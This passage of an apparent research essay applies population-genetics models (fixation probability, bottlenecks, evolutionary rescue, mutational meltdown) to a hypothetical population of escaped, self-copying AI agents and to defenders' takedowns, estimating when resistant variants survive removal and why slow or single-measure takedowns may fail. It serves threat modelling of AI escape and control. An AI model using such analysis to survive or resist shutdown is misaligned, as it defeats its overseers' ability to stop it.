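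In these models, a beneficial variant that enlarges the population can have a much higher chance of establishing than 2s, particularly if most of the growth happens while the variant is still rare. The effect disappears when the population is very large compared with 1/s, because a few copies then increase the total too little to reduce their own risk of dying out. The effect would therefore matter for an escaped AI population only while it was small, unless the variant opened up an enormous amount of hardware at once.

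### Very fast growth

Software can multiply much faster than the 1% or 5% per generation in the earlier examples, and the formula 2(s + r) then fails. If the population doubles each generation, r is 1 and the formula gives a beneficial variant a chance above 200%. The exact equation still works. For a variant with no advantage, it becomes 1 − P = exp(−2P), so P is 0.797. A 1% advantage changes the 2 to 2.02 and raises P to 0.802.

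| Growth per generation | Chance of lasting, no advantage | Chance of lasting, 1% advantage | 2(s + r) for the 1% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0% | 2% |
| 5% | 9.4% | 11.2% | 12% |
| 10% | 17.6% | 19.3% | 22% |
| 20% | 31.4% | 32.8% | 42% |
| 50% | 58.3% | 59.2% | 102% |
| 100% | 79.7% | 80.2% | 202% |

The 1% advantage raises the chance of establishing by two percentage points at constant size and by half a point when the population doubles. Fast growth protects nearly every line that gets through its first few generations, whether or not it is better than the others. Two thirds of the losses in a doubling population happen in the first generation, when 13.5% of individuals leave no successor under the Poisson rule. If instead every agent reliably made one copy and none failed, no line would be lost.

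### Why survival is not fixation

In a large population of constant size, a beneficial variant's chance of surviving the early generations is a good estimate of its chance of fixation. In a fast-growing population these chances can differ greatly, because many lines can survive side by side, but only one variant can take over. Uecker and Hermisson's result therefore excludes populations that grow without limit, where carriers and non-carriers might both last forever.

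If a population of 1,000 agents doubles ten times and then stays at 1,024,000, a neutral variant carried by one of the original agents has about an 80% chance of surviving the expansion. Its chance of eventual fixation is 1 in 1,000, because each original agent is equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole later population. A variant that survives the expansion has about 1,300 copies on average when growth stops. The number of copies then drifts, and the variant has an even chance of lasting more than 3,000 generations, though it will almost certainly disappear eventually. Rapid expansion therefore preserves many neutral differences for a long time without making any of them universal.

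If a variant has a 1% advantage, however, a surviving line has about 1,400 copies after ten doublings, and the chance that drift will still eliminate all of them is negligible. The variant's chance of fixation is therefore close to its chance of surviving the expansion, provided that its advantage lasts and no better variant displaces it. We can work backward from the end of growth to see how much this chance depends on when the variant arises.

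| Doublings still to come when the variant arises | Chance of eventual success with a 1% advantage |
|---|---|
| 10 | 79% |
| 7 | 67% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 1 | 3.9% |
| 0 | 2.0% |

With ten doublings to come, the variant is about 800 times as likely to reach fixation as a neutral one that arises at the same time. In this sense, Otto and Whitlock are right that growth makes selection more effective. Selection hardly affects which lines survive during the expansion, but it has plenty of time to act on the survivors afterward.

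Growth does not speed up that later stage. Uecker and Hermisson point out that an expansion that benefits carriers and non-carriers equally does not affect how the variant's share is expected to change. With a 1% advantage, ten generations raise the average share from 0.10% to 0.11%, whether the population doubles ten times or stays the same size. The lines that survive the doublings end up with slightly more, about 0.14%. When the expansion ends, a variant can therefore be almost certain to succeed eventually and still be absent from more than 99.8% of the agents.

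## Calculating the chance in a shrinking population

In a shrinking population, an ordinary individual leaves fewer than one successor on average, so a new variant's first carriers are more likely to leave none. How much this reduces the variant's chance of establishing depends on how the population declines. Defenders might remove most of an escaped AI population in one takedown, reduce it to a smaller size that it can sustain, or keep removing agents faster than they copy themselves until none are left.

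The calculations below apply to variants whose advantage is unrelated to the cause of the decline, such as an agent that copies itself 10% faster but is as easy to find as any other. The next section covers variants that resist the takedown.

### A single cut

Suppose a takedown removes 90% of agents at random and the population then stays at its new size. A variant with a single copy has a 10% chance of surviving the takedown. If it survives, it has the same prospects as any new variant in a constant population, so its chance of establishing is a tenth of Haldane's figure. For a 1% advantage, that is about 0.2% instead of 2%. In general, if a variant arises just before a cut, its chance of establishing is the usual chance multiplied by the fraction of the population that remains.

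A cut does less harm to variants that arose earlier, because most of their lines have already either died out or produced several copies. If a fraction f of the population remains, Otto and Whitlock's solution for a variant that arose t generations before the cut is

P ≈ 2s / [1 + (1/f − 1) × e^(−st)]

The cut has less effect on variants that arise longer before it. This effect fades at rate s, so it extends much further back in time for weak variants than for strong ones. The table gives a variant's chance of establishing when a 90% cut is coming, as a share of its usual chance.

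| Generations between the variant's appearance and the cut | 1% advantage | 10% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 11% | 23% |
| 20 | 12% | 45% |
| 50 | 15% | 94% |
| 100 | 23% | over 99% |
| 200 | 45% | over 99% |

A cut can also put an established variant back at risk. In a constant population, a variant with a 10% advantage and 50 copies has less than one chance in 10,000 of dying out. If a 90% takedown is about to happen, each copy has a 1.8% chance of founding a lasting line, and the chance that all 50 lines die out is about 41%. The variant would need roughly 500 copies to be as safe as it is with 50 copies and no takedown.

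### A decline to a lower level

Defenders might instead close off most of the hardware that agents can use, leaving the population far above its new carrying capacity. The logistic formula from the previous section covers this case too. Take a population of a million whose carrying capacity has dropped to 100,000, with r = 0.05 (the rate at which it would grow if it were very small). A variant with a 1% advantage then has a chance of

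P = 2 × 0.01 × 100,000 × 0.06 / (0.01 × 100,000 + 0.05 × 1,000,000) = 0.0024

In a stable population, the variant's chance of establishing would be 0.02, more than eight times its chance in the shrinking one. The chance in a shrinking population is higher if the variant arises later, when less of the decline remains.

| Population when the variant arises | Current growth rate | Chance by the logistic formula | 2(s + current growth rate) |
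|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | −45% | 0.24% | below zero |
| 500,000 | −20% | 0.46% | below zero |
| 200,000 | −5% | 1.1% | below zero |
| 110,000 | −0.5% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The last column shows the usual mistake of putting the current rate of decline into the formula for steady growth. That formula assumes the decline will continue at the same rate forever. Here the population shrinks by about 30% in the first generation, but the decline slows quickly, and after 50 generations the population is almost level at 108,000. A negative result from 2(s + r) would mean the variant is certain to die out, but it has a small chance of establishing.

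The mistake is just as serious when a steady decline stops abruptly. If a population shrinks by 5% per generation and then levels off, the exact equation gives a variant with a 1% advantage a 1.2% chance of establishing when the decline lasts 10 generations after the variant appears, and a 0.21% chance when it lasts 50. The formula 2(s + r) gives −8% in both cases. If the decline is much shorter than 1/s generations, treating it as a single cut in population is a better shortcut. Ten generations at −5% leave 60% of the population, and 60% of the usual 2% chance is 1.2%.

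A coming decline also reduces the number of variants that succeed. The fixation flux is the number of new variants per generation that will eventually fix, which equals the number that arise multiplied by each one's chance of fixing. Suppose that in each generation one copy in a million acquires a new variant with a 1% advantage. A stable population of a million then produces one successful variant every 50 generations on average. At the start of the decline in the table, the population is still a million, but it produces only one every 425 generations. After it settles at 100,000, it produces one every 500. Otto and Whitlock conclude that a declining population adapts at a rate closer to that of its lowest size, even before it reaches that size.

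### A decline that does not end

If defenders remove agents faster than the agents copy themselves, and never stop, 2(s + r) is the right formula, provided that s is larger than the rate of decline. Otto and Whitlock solved the exact equation for two slow declines.

| Advantage (s) | Chance at constant size | Chance with 0.1% decline | Chance with 1% decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20% | 0 | 0 |
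| 0.5% | 0.99% | 0.79% | 0 |
| 1% | 1.97% | 1.78% | 0 |
| 5% | 9.37% | 9.19% | 7.50% |

The chance is zero when the advantage is no larger than the rate of decline, because a carrier leaves (1 + s)(1 + r) successors on average, which is then less than one. The variant's numbers shrink until it disappears, however many copies it starts with.

A variant's share of the population can rise even while the number of agents carrying it falls. Suppose that 100,000 of a million agents carry a variant with a 1% advantage, and ordinary agents decline by 5% per generation. After 50 generations, the variant's share has grown from 10% to 15%, but only about 12,700 carriers are left. An investigator who tracked only the share could miss that the variant is disappearing and think it is succeeding.

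When s exceeds the rate of decline, carriers leave more than one successor each on average. If the variant establishes, its carriers eventually become common enough that the whole population grows, and the assumption of an unending decline no longer holds. The 7.50% in the table is therefore also the chance that a single new variant will reverse the decline.

### Bottlenecks and recovery

Escaped agents might recover from a takedown by spreading back onto the machines they had lost. Biologists call such a temporary drop in numbers a bottleneck. According to Otto and Whitlock, a bottleneck that lasts a single generation leaves the fixation flux, the rate at which beneficial variants fix in the population, nearly unchanged.

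If the population falls to a tenth of its size, a copy that exists just before the fall is only a tenth as likely to get through. But the population then grows tenfold, so the line of a copy that does get through is about ten times as likely to last as usual. These effects cancel, leaving a copy that exists just before the fall with about the usual chance overall. In the bottleneck generation, only a tenth as many new variants arise, but each has about ten times the usual chance.

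This cancellation is only approximate, because growth cannot raise a chance above 100%. By the exact equation, a variant with a 1% advantage has a 1.8% chance of establishing, instead of 2.0%, if it arises just before a tenfold bottleneck, and a 0.9% chance if it arises just before a hundredfold one. A longer bottleneck also lowers the chance. If the population stays at a tenth of its size for 20 generations before recovering, the chance is 0.8%.

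Repeated bottlenecks are much more harmful to new variants. They are routine in laboratory evolution experiments, where researchers let microbes multiply, then move a small fraction to fresh food, often every day. *The Probability That Beneficial Mutations Are Lost in Populations with Periodic Bottlenecks* (Wahl and Gerrish, 2001) derives the chance of loss under this regime. In such models, the transfer takes cells regardless of type, so a variant benefits from its advantage only while the population is growing.

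*Frequent, infinitesimal bottlenecks maximize the rate of microbial adaptation* (Delaney, Letten and Engelstädter, 2023) corrected some earlier assumptions about chance but kept this one. In its model, a variant that multiplies 10% faster has a 37% chance of lasting if it arises right after a hundredfold cut, when it has a whole growth phase ahead of it. If it arises right before the next cut, the chance is 0.37%. Repeated hundredfold cuts reduce the rate at which successful variants arise to about 5% of what it would be if cells were removed continuously and the population stayed at its peak size. Twofold cuts reduce it to 69%.

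The two results are compatible. The rate in Delaney and colleagues' formula is proportional to the harmonic mean of the population's size, the same average that Ewens found for fluctuating populations. One brief low point hardly changes that average over a long period, but a low point in every cycle keeps it low. In the snowshoe hares that Otto and Whitlock studied, the boom-and-bust cycle reduces the fixation flux to about a quarter of that in a constant population of the same average size.

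Whether selection continues during a decline matters little if the decline takes one generation, but more if it is slow. In the earlier example of a 5% decline lasting 50 generations, the variant's chance is 0.21% if agents keep copying themselves throughout. If they stop copying and defenders remove them at random, the variant gets no benefit from faster copying until the decline ends, and its chance is 0.15%.

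### Harmful variants

A smaller population also has stronger drift, which makes harmful variants more likely to fix. Selection changes a variant's share by about the same proportion in a small population as in a large one, but chance changes it more, because luck averages out less across fewer individuals. A slightly harmful variant can therefore spread despite selection until every individual has it.

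To calculate this chance, Otto and Whitlock first find an effective size, Ne. This is the population's current size N multiplied by the ratio of two chances for a beneficial variant of the same strength: its chance in the changing population and its usual chance at constant size. They then put Ne into Kimura's formula, with s negative:

P = (1 − e^(−2sNe/N)) / (1 − e^(−2sNe))

For example, if a population of 100 will halve in ten generations, a variant with a 1% advantage has 52.5% of its usual chance of establishing, so the effective population size, Ne, is 52.5. For a harmful variant with s = −0.01, the formula gives a 0.57% chance. Otto and Whitlock checked this with a million simulated runs for each case.

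| Population | Fixed with 1% advantage | Fixed with 1% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 2.27% | 0.30% |
| Falls from 100 to 50 after ten generations | 1.64% | 0.57% |

The beneficial variant was about 7.5 times as likely to fix as the harmful one in the constant population, but only 2.9 times as likely in the population that halved.

These effects occur only in small populations. Whitlock and Bürger (2004) explain in *Fixation of New Mutations in Small Populations* that a harmful variant's chance of fixing falls almost exponentially as the effective population size rises. A variant with a 1% disadvantage has a 4.1% chance in a constant population of 20, close to a neutral variant's 5%. In a constant population of 1,000, its chance is about 4 in 100 billion. A takedown that reduced a million agents to 100,000 would therefore not help such a variant to fix, but one that left only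 a hundred might.

If harmful variants keep fixing, they can start a feedback loop called mutational meltdown. Each fixed variant lowers the average number of successors, and once individuals can no longer replace themselves, the population shrinks. Drift then becomes stronger, so harmful variants fix more often and the population shrinks further. Whitlock and Bürger calculate that mildly harmful variants do the most damage, because severely harmful ones rarely fix and very mild ones make little difference even when they fix.

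Populations that reproduce by copying are especially vulnerable. Once the last individuals without a harmful mutation have died out by chance, the others cannot recreate them by combining healthy parts from two parents. *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates* (Lansch-Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues, 2022) models this process. In one example, the population is limited to 1,000 individuals, each initially able to leave two successors. Every generation adds an average of one mutation per individual, and each mutation reduces this capacity by 0.5%. The population stays at its limit until individuals carry about 138 mutations on average. By the model's formula, it then dies out in about 53 generations.

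Experiments with bacteria show the first part of this process. *How bottlenecks shape adaptive potential* (Gamblin, Marrec and Olazcuaga) describes a strain of *E. coli* with an unusually high mutation rate that researchers repeatedly reduced to a single cell. Its average fitness fell steadily as harmful mutations accumulated.

Escaped agents that copied their files exactly would avoid most of this damage, and an agent that kept an unedited backup could undo harmful changes by restoring it. Meltdown is a more plausible risk for agents that constantly rewrite their own prompts, memories or code and keep no original.

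A small population can also fail because it produces too few beneficial mutations, not only because it accumulates harmful ones. Mawass, Matheson and colleagues compare these two dangers in a model of sexually reproducing organisms in *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations* (2026). In their main example, gains from beneficial mutations just offset losses from harmful ones at a population of about 3,700. If the population falls slightly below that size, the loss of beneficial mutations does 85% as much damage as the extra harmful ones. When the environment also worsens, even slowly, the shortage of beneficial mutations usually becomes the greater danger.

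If defenders kept improving their methods, the environment would keep getting worse for escaped agents. But both dangers build up over the many generations that variants take to fix, so a fast takedown would eliminate the population before either had much effect.

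## When the variant resists the cause of the decline

Decline hinders an ordinary variant because its carriers disappear for the same reason as the rest of the population. A variant that protects its carriers from the cause of the decline can grow in number while the total falls. Otto and Whitlock give the example of insects exposed to a new pesticide. A resistance variant may have been useless or even harmful before the spraying. Once spraying starts, its carriers leave more than one successor each on average, because the pesticide does not kill them and the deaths of other insects reduce competition. Such a variant is very likely to fix even though the population is shrinking.

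A partly resistant variant may still die out. Suppose that ordinary insects leave 0.5 successors on average after spraying and partly resistant ones leave 0.9. The variant has a large advantage (s = 0.8) and its share rises quickly, but its numbers fall by 10% per generation until it disappears. A fully resistant insect that leaves 1.05 successors on average has about a 9% chance of founding a lasting line. It keeps that chance if a stronger dose cuts the ordinary insects to 0.1 successors, as long as the dose does not harm resistant ones. A variant's chance therefore depends on how many successors its own carriers leave, and the rest of the population affects that chance only through competition.

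### The chance of rescue

When a variant of this kind lets a declining population recover, biologists call the recovery evolutionary rescue. *Modeling evolutionary rescue*, by Uecker, Osmond and colleagues, traces the term to a 1995 paper by Gomulkiewicz and Holt, which described a race between adaptation and extinction. If the population adapts in time, its size follows a U-shaped curve, falling while the ordinary type dies out and rising again as the resistant type takes over.

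Orr and Unckless (2008), in *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation*, derived the standard formula for the chance of rescue. Let N0 be the population's size when the decline starts and d the proportion by which ordinary individuals decline each generation, so that r = −d. After t generations, N0(1 − d)^t of them are left. If each acquires a resistant variant with chance U per generation, the average number of resistant variants that arise over the whole decline is

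N0 U × [1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + …] = N0 U / d

Each one establishes with probability P, so N0UP/d of them succeed on average. The number of successes follows the Poisson distribution, so the chance of no success at all is e^(−N0UP/d), which gives

chance of rescue = 1 − exp(−N0 U P / d)

For example, a population starts with 100,000 agents and produces one resistant variant per million copies per generation. Each variant establishes with probability P = 0.1, which means that a resistant agent leaves about 1.05 successors on average. If ordinary agents decline by 10% per generation, an average of one resistant variant arises during the decline, and the chance of rescue is about 9.5%. If they decline by 50% per generation, the average is 0.2 variants and the chance of rescue is 2%.

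Waiting longer hardly improves these odds, because most variants arise while the population is still large. When a population shrinking by 10% per generation is rescued, there is a 65% chance that the variant responsible arose in the first ten generations. If the population shrinks by 50% per generation, there is a 97% chance that it arose in the first five.

The chance of rescue depends heavily on U, which nobody has measured for AI agents. In the 10% decline, raising U tenfold increases the chance of rescue from 9.5% to 63%, and raising it a hundredfold makes rescue nearly certain. U may also depend on how severe the threat is. Uecker and colleagues cite an experiment in which the rate at which *E. coli* mutated to resistance fell as the antibiotic concentration rose.

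P can also depend on the severity of the decline. In Orr and Unckless's examples, the variant offsets the cause of the decline instead of escaping it completely, so P is about 2(s − d). With 10,000 individuals, U = 0.000001 and a 3% advantage, the chance of rescue is 3.9% when the population declines by 1% per generation and 1.0% when it declines by 2%. In this example, doubling the rate of decline halves both the number of variants that arise and each one's chance of establishing.

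The approximation 2(s − d) can be badly wrong when the decline is fast. Azevedo and Olofsson (2021), in *A branching process model of evolutionary rescue*, solved the same model without assuming that s, d and U are small. In one of their examples, 10,000 individuals decline by 9% per generation, the variant has a 10% advantage and one offspring in 1,000 acquires it. The approximation gives an 89% chance of rescue, but the exact answer is 18%. Subtracting 9% from 10% suggests that carriers increase by 1% per generation, but they leave an average of 0.91 × 1.1 = 1.001 successors each, an increase of 0.1%. Multiplying the two factors first and then using Haldane's equation to find P avoids this error.

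Another problem with fast declines appears in Azevedo and Olofsson's count of new variants. The sum above gives every member of the original population a chance to acquire resistance before any losses occur. If variants arise only when an agent produces a successor, the average number of new variants is N0U(1 − d)/d. Using this number lowers the 9.5% in the earlier example only to 8.6%, but it halves the 2% for the faster decline.

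A variant too weak to stop the decline can still give a better one more time to arise. If d = 0.5, an ordinary agent's line totals two agent-generations on average, counting each agent once for every generation it is present. If partial resistance slows its carriers' decline to 10% per generation, each line averages ten, so full resistance has five times as many chances to arise. Carja and Plotkin (2019), in *Evolutionary Rescue Through Partly Heritable Phenotypic Variability*, found this effect in simulations. Their variant's carriers differed in how well they coped with the new conditions, and offspring only sometimes inherited their parents' ability to cope. The variant could not save the population by itself, but it prolonged the decline and raised the chance that a separate resistance mutation would save it.

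Rescue also requires successors to inherit everything that resistance depends on. Dewan and Uecker (2025), in *Evolutionary rescue of bacterial populations by heterozygosity on multicopy plasmids*, model bacteria that need two versions of a plasmid (a piece of DNA separate from the chromosome) to survive two antibiotics at once. In the simplest case, a cell has one plasmid of each version, copies both before dividing, and passes two of the four to each daughter at random. In a third of divisions, each daughter receives two plasmids of the same version, and its line eventually dies out. Cells with both versions must therefore divide more than three times as fast as they die to have any chance of rescuing the population. If an agent's resistance needed several components and its copies often lost one, P would be lower for the same reason.

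### Variants already present when the decline starts

Some members of a population may already be resistant when the decline starts. If there are 20 resistant copies, each with a chance P = 0.1 of founding a lasting line, the chance that all their lines die out is 0.9^20, so the chance of rescue is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. This calculation does not include the rate at which ordinary agents decline. A faster takedown leaves less time for new resistant variants to arise, but it does not remove those that already exist.

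The next table combines both sources of rescue for the population of 100,000.

| Resistant copies at the start | Chance of rescue, 10% decline | Chance of rescue, 50% decline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 19% | 12% |
| 5 | 47% | 42% |
| 20 | 89% | 88% |
| 50 | over 99% | over 99% |

Orr and Unckless emphasize that the number of resistant copies matters, not their share of the population. Twenty copies are only 0.02% of 100,000 agents, but they are as likely to rescue that population as 20 copies among 1,000. A 95% chance of rescue requires about 3/P copies, or 30 in this example.

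The number of resistant copies that exist before the decline depends on how much resistance reduces reproduction in normal conditions. In a population that has long been stable, selection removes resistant copies as new ones arise, and their average number settles at N0U divided by the fractional reduction in reproduction. With the same N0 and U, a variant that reduces reproduction by 0.5% has 20 copies on average.

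A population that averages 20 resistant copies is much less likely to be rescued than one with exactly 20. New resistant variants arise only once every ten generations in this population, and most of their lines soon die out, while a few grow large. About half the time, the population has no more than two resistant copies. Orr and Unckless's formula accounts for this variation and gives a 38% chance of rescue from existing variants, compared with 88% with exactly 20 copies.

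Existing variants matter most when the decline is fast. According to another of Orr and Unckless's formulas, they are the more likely source of rescue in a 10% decline as long as resistance reduced fitness by less than about 9% before the decline. In a 1% decline, new variants have more time to arise, so they are the more likely source unless that reduction was below about 0.5%.

### How an earlier expansion supplies resistant copies

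A population that has only recently expanded will not have reached this long-term balance, but the expansion can produce resistant copies. Suppose resistance does not affect copying until the takedown. In a generation when the population has N members, NU resistant variants arise on average. Each variant's line then grows in step with the population and has N0/N copies on average when the population reaches N0. The product of the two is N0U, so every generation of growth adds the same average number of resistant copies to the final population.

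If one agent's descendants double every generation, they reach 100,000 in about 17 generations and include 1.7 resistant copies on average. If they grow by 5% per generation, they take 236 generations to reach that size and include about 24 resistant copies on average. Slower growth leaves more time for resistance to arise before the takedown begins.

Populations also vary widely around these averages. A variant that arises early can leave thousands of copies, but most expansions produce no resistant variant. If no agent fails during the 17 doublings, about 82% of populations have no resistant copies when growth ends. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück used this unevenness in a 1943 experiment. They grew many bacterial cultures from a few cells each, exposed each culture to a lethal virus on its own dish and counted the surviving colonies. The counts varied far more than they would have if the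 virus had caused the mutations, which showed that resistance had arisen during growth, before exposure. Uecker and colleagues point out that this was in effect a rescue experiment, in which the share of dishes with any colonies gives the chance of rescue.

Rapid growth also preserves many neutral differences, and a takedown can make one of them determine which agents survive. The variant with that difference can then quickly become the majority because the others are disappearing. If a population of 100,000 agents includes 20 resistant copies and the rest halve each generation, the resistant copies outnumber the rest after about 12 generations, when fewer than 100 agents remain. An ordinary variant with a 10% advantage would need about 90 generations after establishment to approach a majority in a constant population of 100,000.

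Anything else the surviving agents pass on becomes common too, even if it has nothing to do with resistance. If a single agent founds the recovered population, all of its heritable features become universal. *Soft Selective Sweeps in Evolutionary Rescue* (Wilson, Pennings and Petrov, 2017) shows that several resistant lines usually contribute when rescue is likely, which preserves more of the original variety. With 20 resistant copies and P = 0.1, two or more lines survive in 69% of rescues. When rescue depends on new variants and has a 9.5% chance, two or more lines survive in about 5% of rescues.

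### When competitors disappear

The loss of ordinary individuals can speed up the growth of resistant ones by leaving them more resources. In Wilson and colleagues' model, resistant individuals reproduce more slowly the closer the whole population is to its limit. One simulated case starts with 10,000 ordinary individuals and a limit of 10,000, and resistant individuals have 1.3 births per death without crowding. Resistant numbers cannot grow until the ordinary population falls to about 2,300, which takes 15 generations if the ordinary population declines at a rate of 0.1 per generation and five if the rate is 0.3. Once the ordinary type has gone, a resistant individual has a 23% chance of founding a lasting line.

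However, the ordinary population produces about 77% of its resistant variants before resistant numbers can grow. Most of these arise when crowding is severe and soon die out. In Orr and Unckless's simulations, crowding made rescue less likely than their formula predicted for the same reason. The formula therefore overestimates the chance of rescue when used with the value of P for an uncrowded environment.

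A more severe threat leaves less time for resistant variants to arise, but it also removes their competitors sooner. In many models of drug treatment, according to Uecker and colleagues, resistance is most likely at intermediate doses, which are strong enough to remove competitors but do little harm to resistant cells. In more recent models, resistance is most likely near the lowest effective dose, so a dose low enough to make resistance unlikely would also fail as a treatment. Defenders who slowed a takedown to avoid favoring resistant agents might likewise make it ineffective.

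Escaped agents would gain from the loss of competitors only if they could use the hardware left behind. If defenders closed off each machine after removing an agent from it, the carrying capacity would fall along with the population and the survivors would have no extra room.

Losing the others can even be harmful if the survivors depended on them. In a 2025 experiment that Uecker and colleagues describe, Melero-Jiménez and colleagues exposed to stress two strains of *E. coli* that fed each other. Usually only one strain recovered, by evolving to live without its partner.

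### Laboratory tests of rescue

In 2009, Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez exposed hundreds of yeast populations to salt concentrations that normally kill yeast. As Uecker and colleagues recount, population size followed the U-shaped curve that theory predicts. Bell and Gonzalez used the curve to estimate what share of cells had been resistant at the start, and a separate count of cells grown on plates gave a consistent figure. The estimate also correctly predicted the population size below which rescue became unlikely, roughly the size at which a population contains one resistant cell on average. In 2013, Martin and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that the chance of rescue rose with population size as the formula predicts.

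Bell and Gonzalez's threshold assumes that a single resistant cell is almost certain to found a lasting line. If P were 0.1, a population would need about ten resistant copies to have a similar chance.

A population's history also affects its chance of rescue. In another experiment covered by the review, researchers moved 80 populations of flour beetles to a harsh new environment for six generations. None of the populations that had stayed diverse died out, but more than 20% of those that had been through an earlier bottleneck did. Similarly, a takedown that fails to eliminate a population of agents might make the next takedown more effective by removing variants that could have resisted it. The first takedown would not help in this way if its survivors were resistant to the second.

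Experiments also broadly support the predictions that rescue is more likely when mutations are more frequent and when conditions worsen more slowly. But Uecker and colleagues know of no experiment that tests whether rescue is more likely when the resistant type can grow faster. There is therefore less direct evidence for the role of P in the formula than for the role of population size.

Doctors often combine drugs so that a cell must resist all of them to survive. If resistance to each of two drugs arises independently in one copy per million, both arise together in one per trillion. For the population of 100,000 declining by 10% per generation, the formula gives a one in ten million chance that a single new variant rescues it.

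The review also describes work by Gifford and colleagues (2023), who tested how a higher mutation rate changes this. They exposed *E. coli* to one or two antibiotics and varied the starting share of mutators, cells that mutate unusually often. Mutators made resistance to both drugs more likely, even when the researchers applied only one, and a model fitted closely to the experiment reproduced the results. Agents that deliberately rewrite themselves might resemble mutators more than ordinary cells. If so, two simultaneous takedown measures would protect much less well than we would expect from the one-in-a-trillion figure.

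## How many variants succeed during growth, and whether they become the majority

The idea that early expansion is the decisive period for an escaped AI population combines two claims. The first is that most successful variants arise early, when growth protects them from loss by chance, and the second is that these early variants go on to make up most of the population. Growth affects how many variants succeed much more than it affects their share of the population.

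### Counting successful variants

For agents that reproduce by copying, the fixation flux is N × U × P, where N × U is the average number of new beneficial variants per generation and P is each one's chance of success. (Otto and Whitlock write 2NUP because the animals and plants in their model have two copies of each gene.) In a steadily growing population, P is about 2(s + r) instead of 2s, where s is the variant's advantage and r is the growth rate. The flux is therefore 1 + r/s times as high as in a constant population of the same size, or six times as high for a 1% advantage and 5% growth.

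But early in an expansion N is small, so few variants arise. Take the earlier example of a population that starts at 5% growth per generation and levels off at a million, with s = 0.01. Suppose that it starts from one agent and that U is 0.00001, so one copy in 100,000 acquires a new variant with this advantage in each generation. The expected number of successes is the flux added up over time, ∫ NUP dt. The population grows by rN(1 − N/K) per generation, so dt can be replaced by dN / [rN(1 − N/K)]. With the logistic formula for P, this gives

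successes = ∫ U × [2sK(s + r) / (sK + rN)] × dN / [r(1 − N/K)]

Let x be the population as a fraction of capacity, N/K. The integrand then splits into two terms that each integrate to a logarithm, and the number of successes by the time the population reaches x is

(2UKs/r) × ln[(1 + rx/s) / (1 − x)]

In the example, this is 4 × ln[(1 + 5x)/(1 − x)]. It comes to 0.24 when the population reaches 1% of capacity and 7.8 when it reaches half.

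The first figure can be checked by hand. Growth is almost exponential up to 10,000 agents, so the population has accumulated about 10,000/0.05 = 200,000 agent-generations by then. These produce two new variants on average, each with a 12% chance of success, which gives 0.24 expected successes. Adding up NUP numerically over the same generations gives 7.8, matching the second figure.

| Population | Generations spent there | New variants | Average chance of success | Successful variants |
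|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 184 | 2 | 11.7% | 0.24 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 48 | 19 | 9.5% | 1.8 |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 44 | 118 | 4.9% | 5.7 |
| 500,000 to 900,000 | 44 | 322 | 2.6% | 8.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 44 (for comparison) | 439 | 2.0% | 8.8 |

The population stays below 10,000 agents for two thirds of the time it takes to reach half capacity, but only 3% of the successful variants arise in that period. These early variants have the best chances of success, but too few arise to add much to the total. Raising U multiplies every number in the last column by the same factor, so the 3% does not change.

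The flux rises throughout the expansion and then stays at 0.2 successful variants per generation, or one every five generations. As Otto and Whitlock point out, growth makes the flux approach its final level faster than the population does. In this example, the flux is at 60% of its final level when the population is at 20% of capacity. If every variant had only the 2% chance of success it would have in a constant population, about 2.8 would succeed by the time the population reached half capacity, instead of 7.8.

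Faster growth produces fewer successes by the time the population reaches a given size. During steady growth, the expected number of successes by size N is about 2UN(1 + s/r). A higher r gives each variant a better chance but leaves fewer generations in which variants can arise, and these effects nearly cancel. The expected number by 10,000 agents would be 0.4 at 1% growth and 0.24 at 5%.

Cancer researchers study a similar problem, because a tumor is a growing population of cells in which some mutations, called drivers, speed up growth. *On measuring selection in cancer from subclonal mutation frequencies* (Bozic, Paterson and Waclaw, 2019) uses the result that the number of drivers produced by the time a tumor reaches a given size follows a Poisson distribution. For the AI population in the example, the same rule gives a 79% chance that no successful variant has arisen by 10,000 agents,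 and a 50% chance that at least one has arisen by about 31,000.

### How growth affects a variant's share

Growth that benefits carriers and non-carriers equally leaves a variant's share unchanged, so only its advantage makes the share tend to rise.

The simplest way to calculate the rise is to use the variant's odds, the number of carriers divided by the number of non-carriers. Selection multiplies the odds by 1 + s, or about e^s, in each generation. A population growing at rate r takes about ln(N1/N0)/r generations to go from N0 to N1. Over that time, the odds are multiplied by

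e^(s × ln(N1/N0)/r) = (N1/N0)^(s/r)

With s = 0.01 and r = 0.05, the exponent is 0.2, and a thousandfold expansion multiplies the odds by only about 4. A variant that starts at 0.1% of the population ends at about 0.4%.

| s/r | Odds multiplied by, thousandfold expansion | Odds multiplied by, 100,000-fold expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

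*General formulation of Luria-Delbrück distribution of the number of mutants* (2015) derives an equivalent formula. A mutant that appears when the population is n has (N/n)^c copies when the population reaches N, where c is the mutant's growth rate divided by the ordinary one, here 1 + s/r. Ordinary individuals multiply by N/n over the same period, and dividing the mutant's factor by this one gives the odds formula.

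When growth is fast, the exponent should be ln(1 + s)/ln(1 + r). For a 10% advantage in a population that doubles every generation, the exponent is 0.14, so a thousandfold expansion multiplies the odds by 2.6. Growth therefore protects a new variant most when r is large compared with s, but selection then has the least time to raise the variant's share.

### The head start of early variants

An early variant does have one lasting benefit, a larger starting share of the population. One copy among 1,000 agents has a thousand times the share of one copy among a million.

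Its effective starting point is better still if its line survives, because surviving lines had good luck in their first generations. Uecker and Hermisson show that such a line later behaves as if it had started with more copies and grown at the average rate. This starting number varies randomly from line to line and averages 1/P. For a 1% variant that survives, it is therefore about 8 copies on average if the variant arose at the start of the example expansion, and 50 if it arose in a constant population. The second number is larger because a line needs more luck to survive without growth.

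A variant that arises in a population of N starts with odds of about 1/(PN). These odds grow by a factor of e^s per generation, so the variant reaches half the population after roughly ln(PN)/s generations. The growth rate affects this time only through P. The table applies this rule to variants with a 1% advantage that survive in the example population, counting generations from the first agent.

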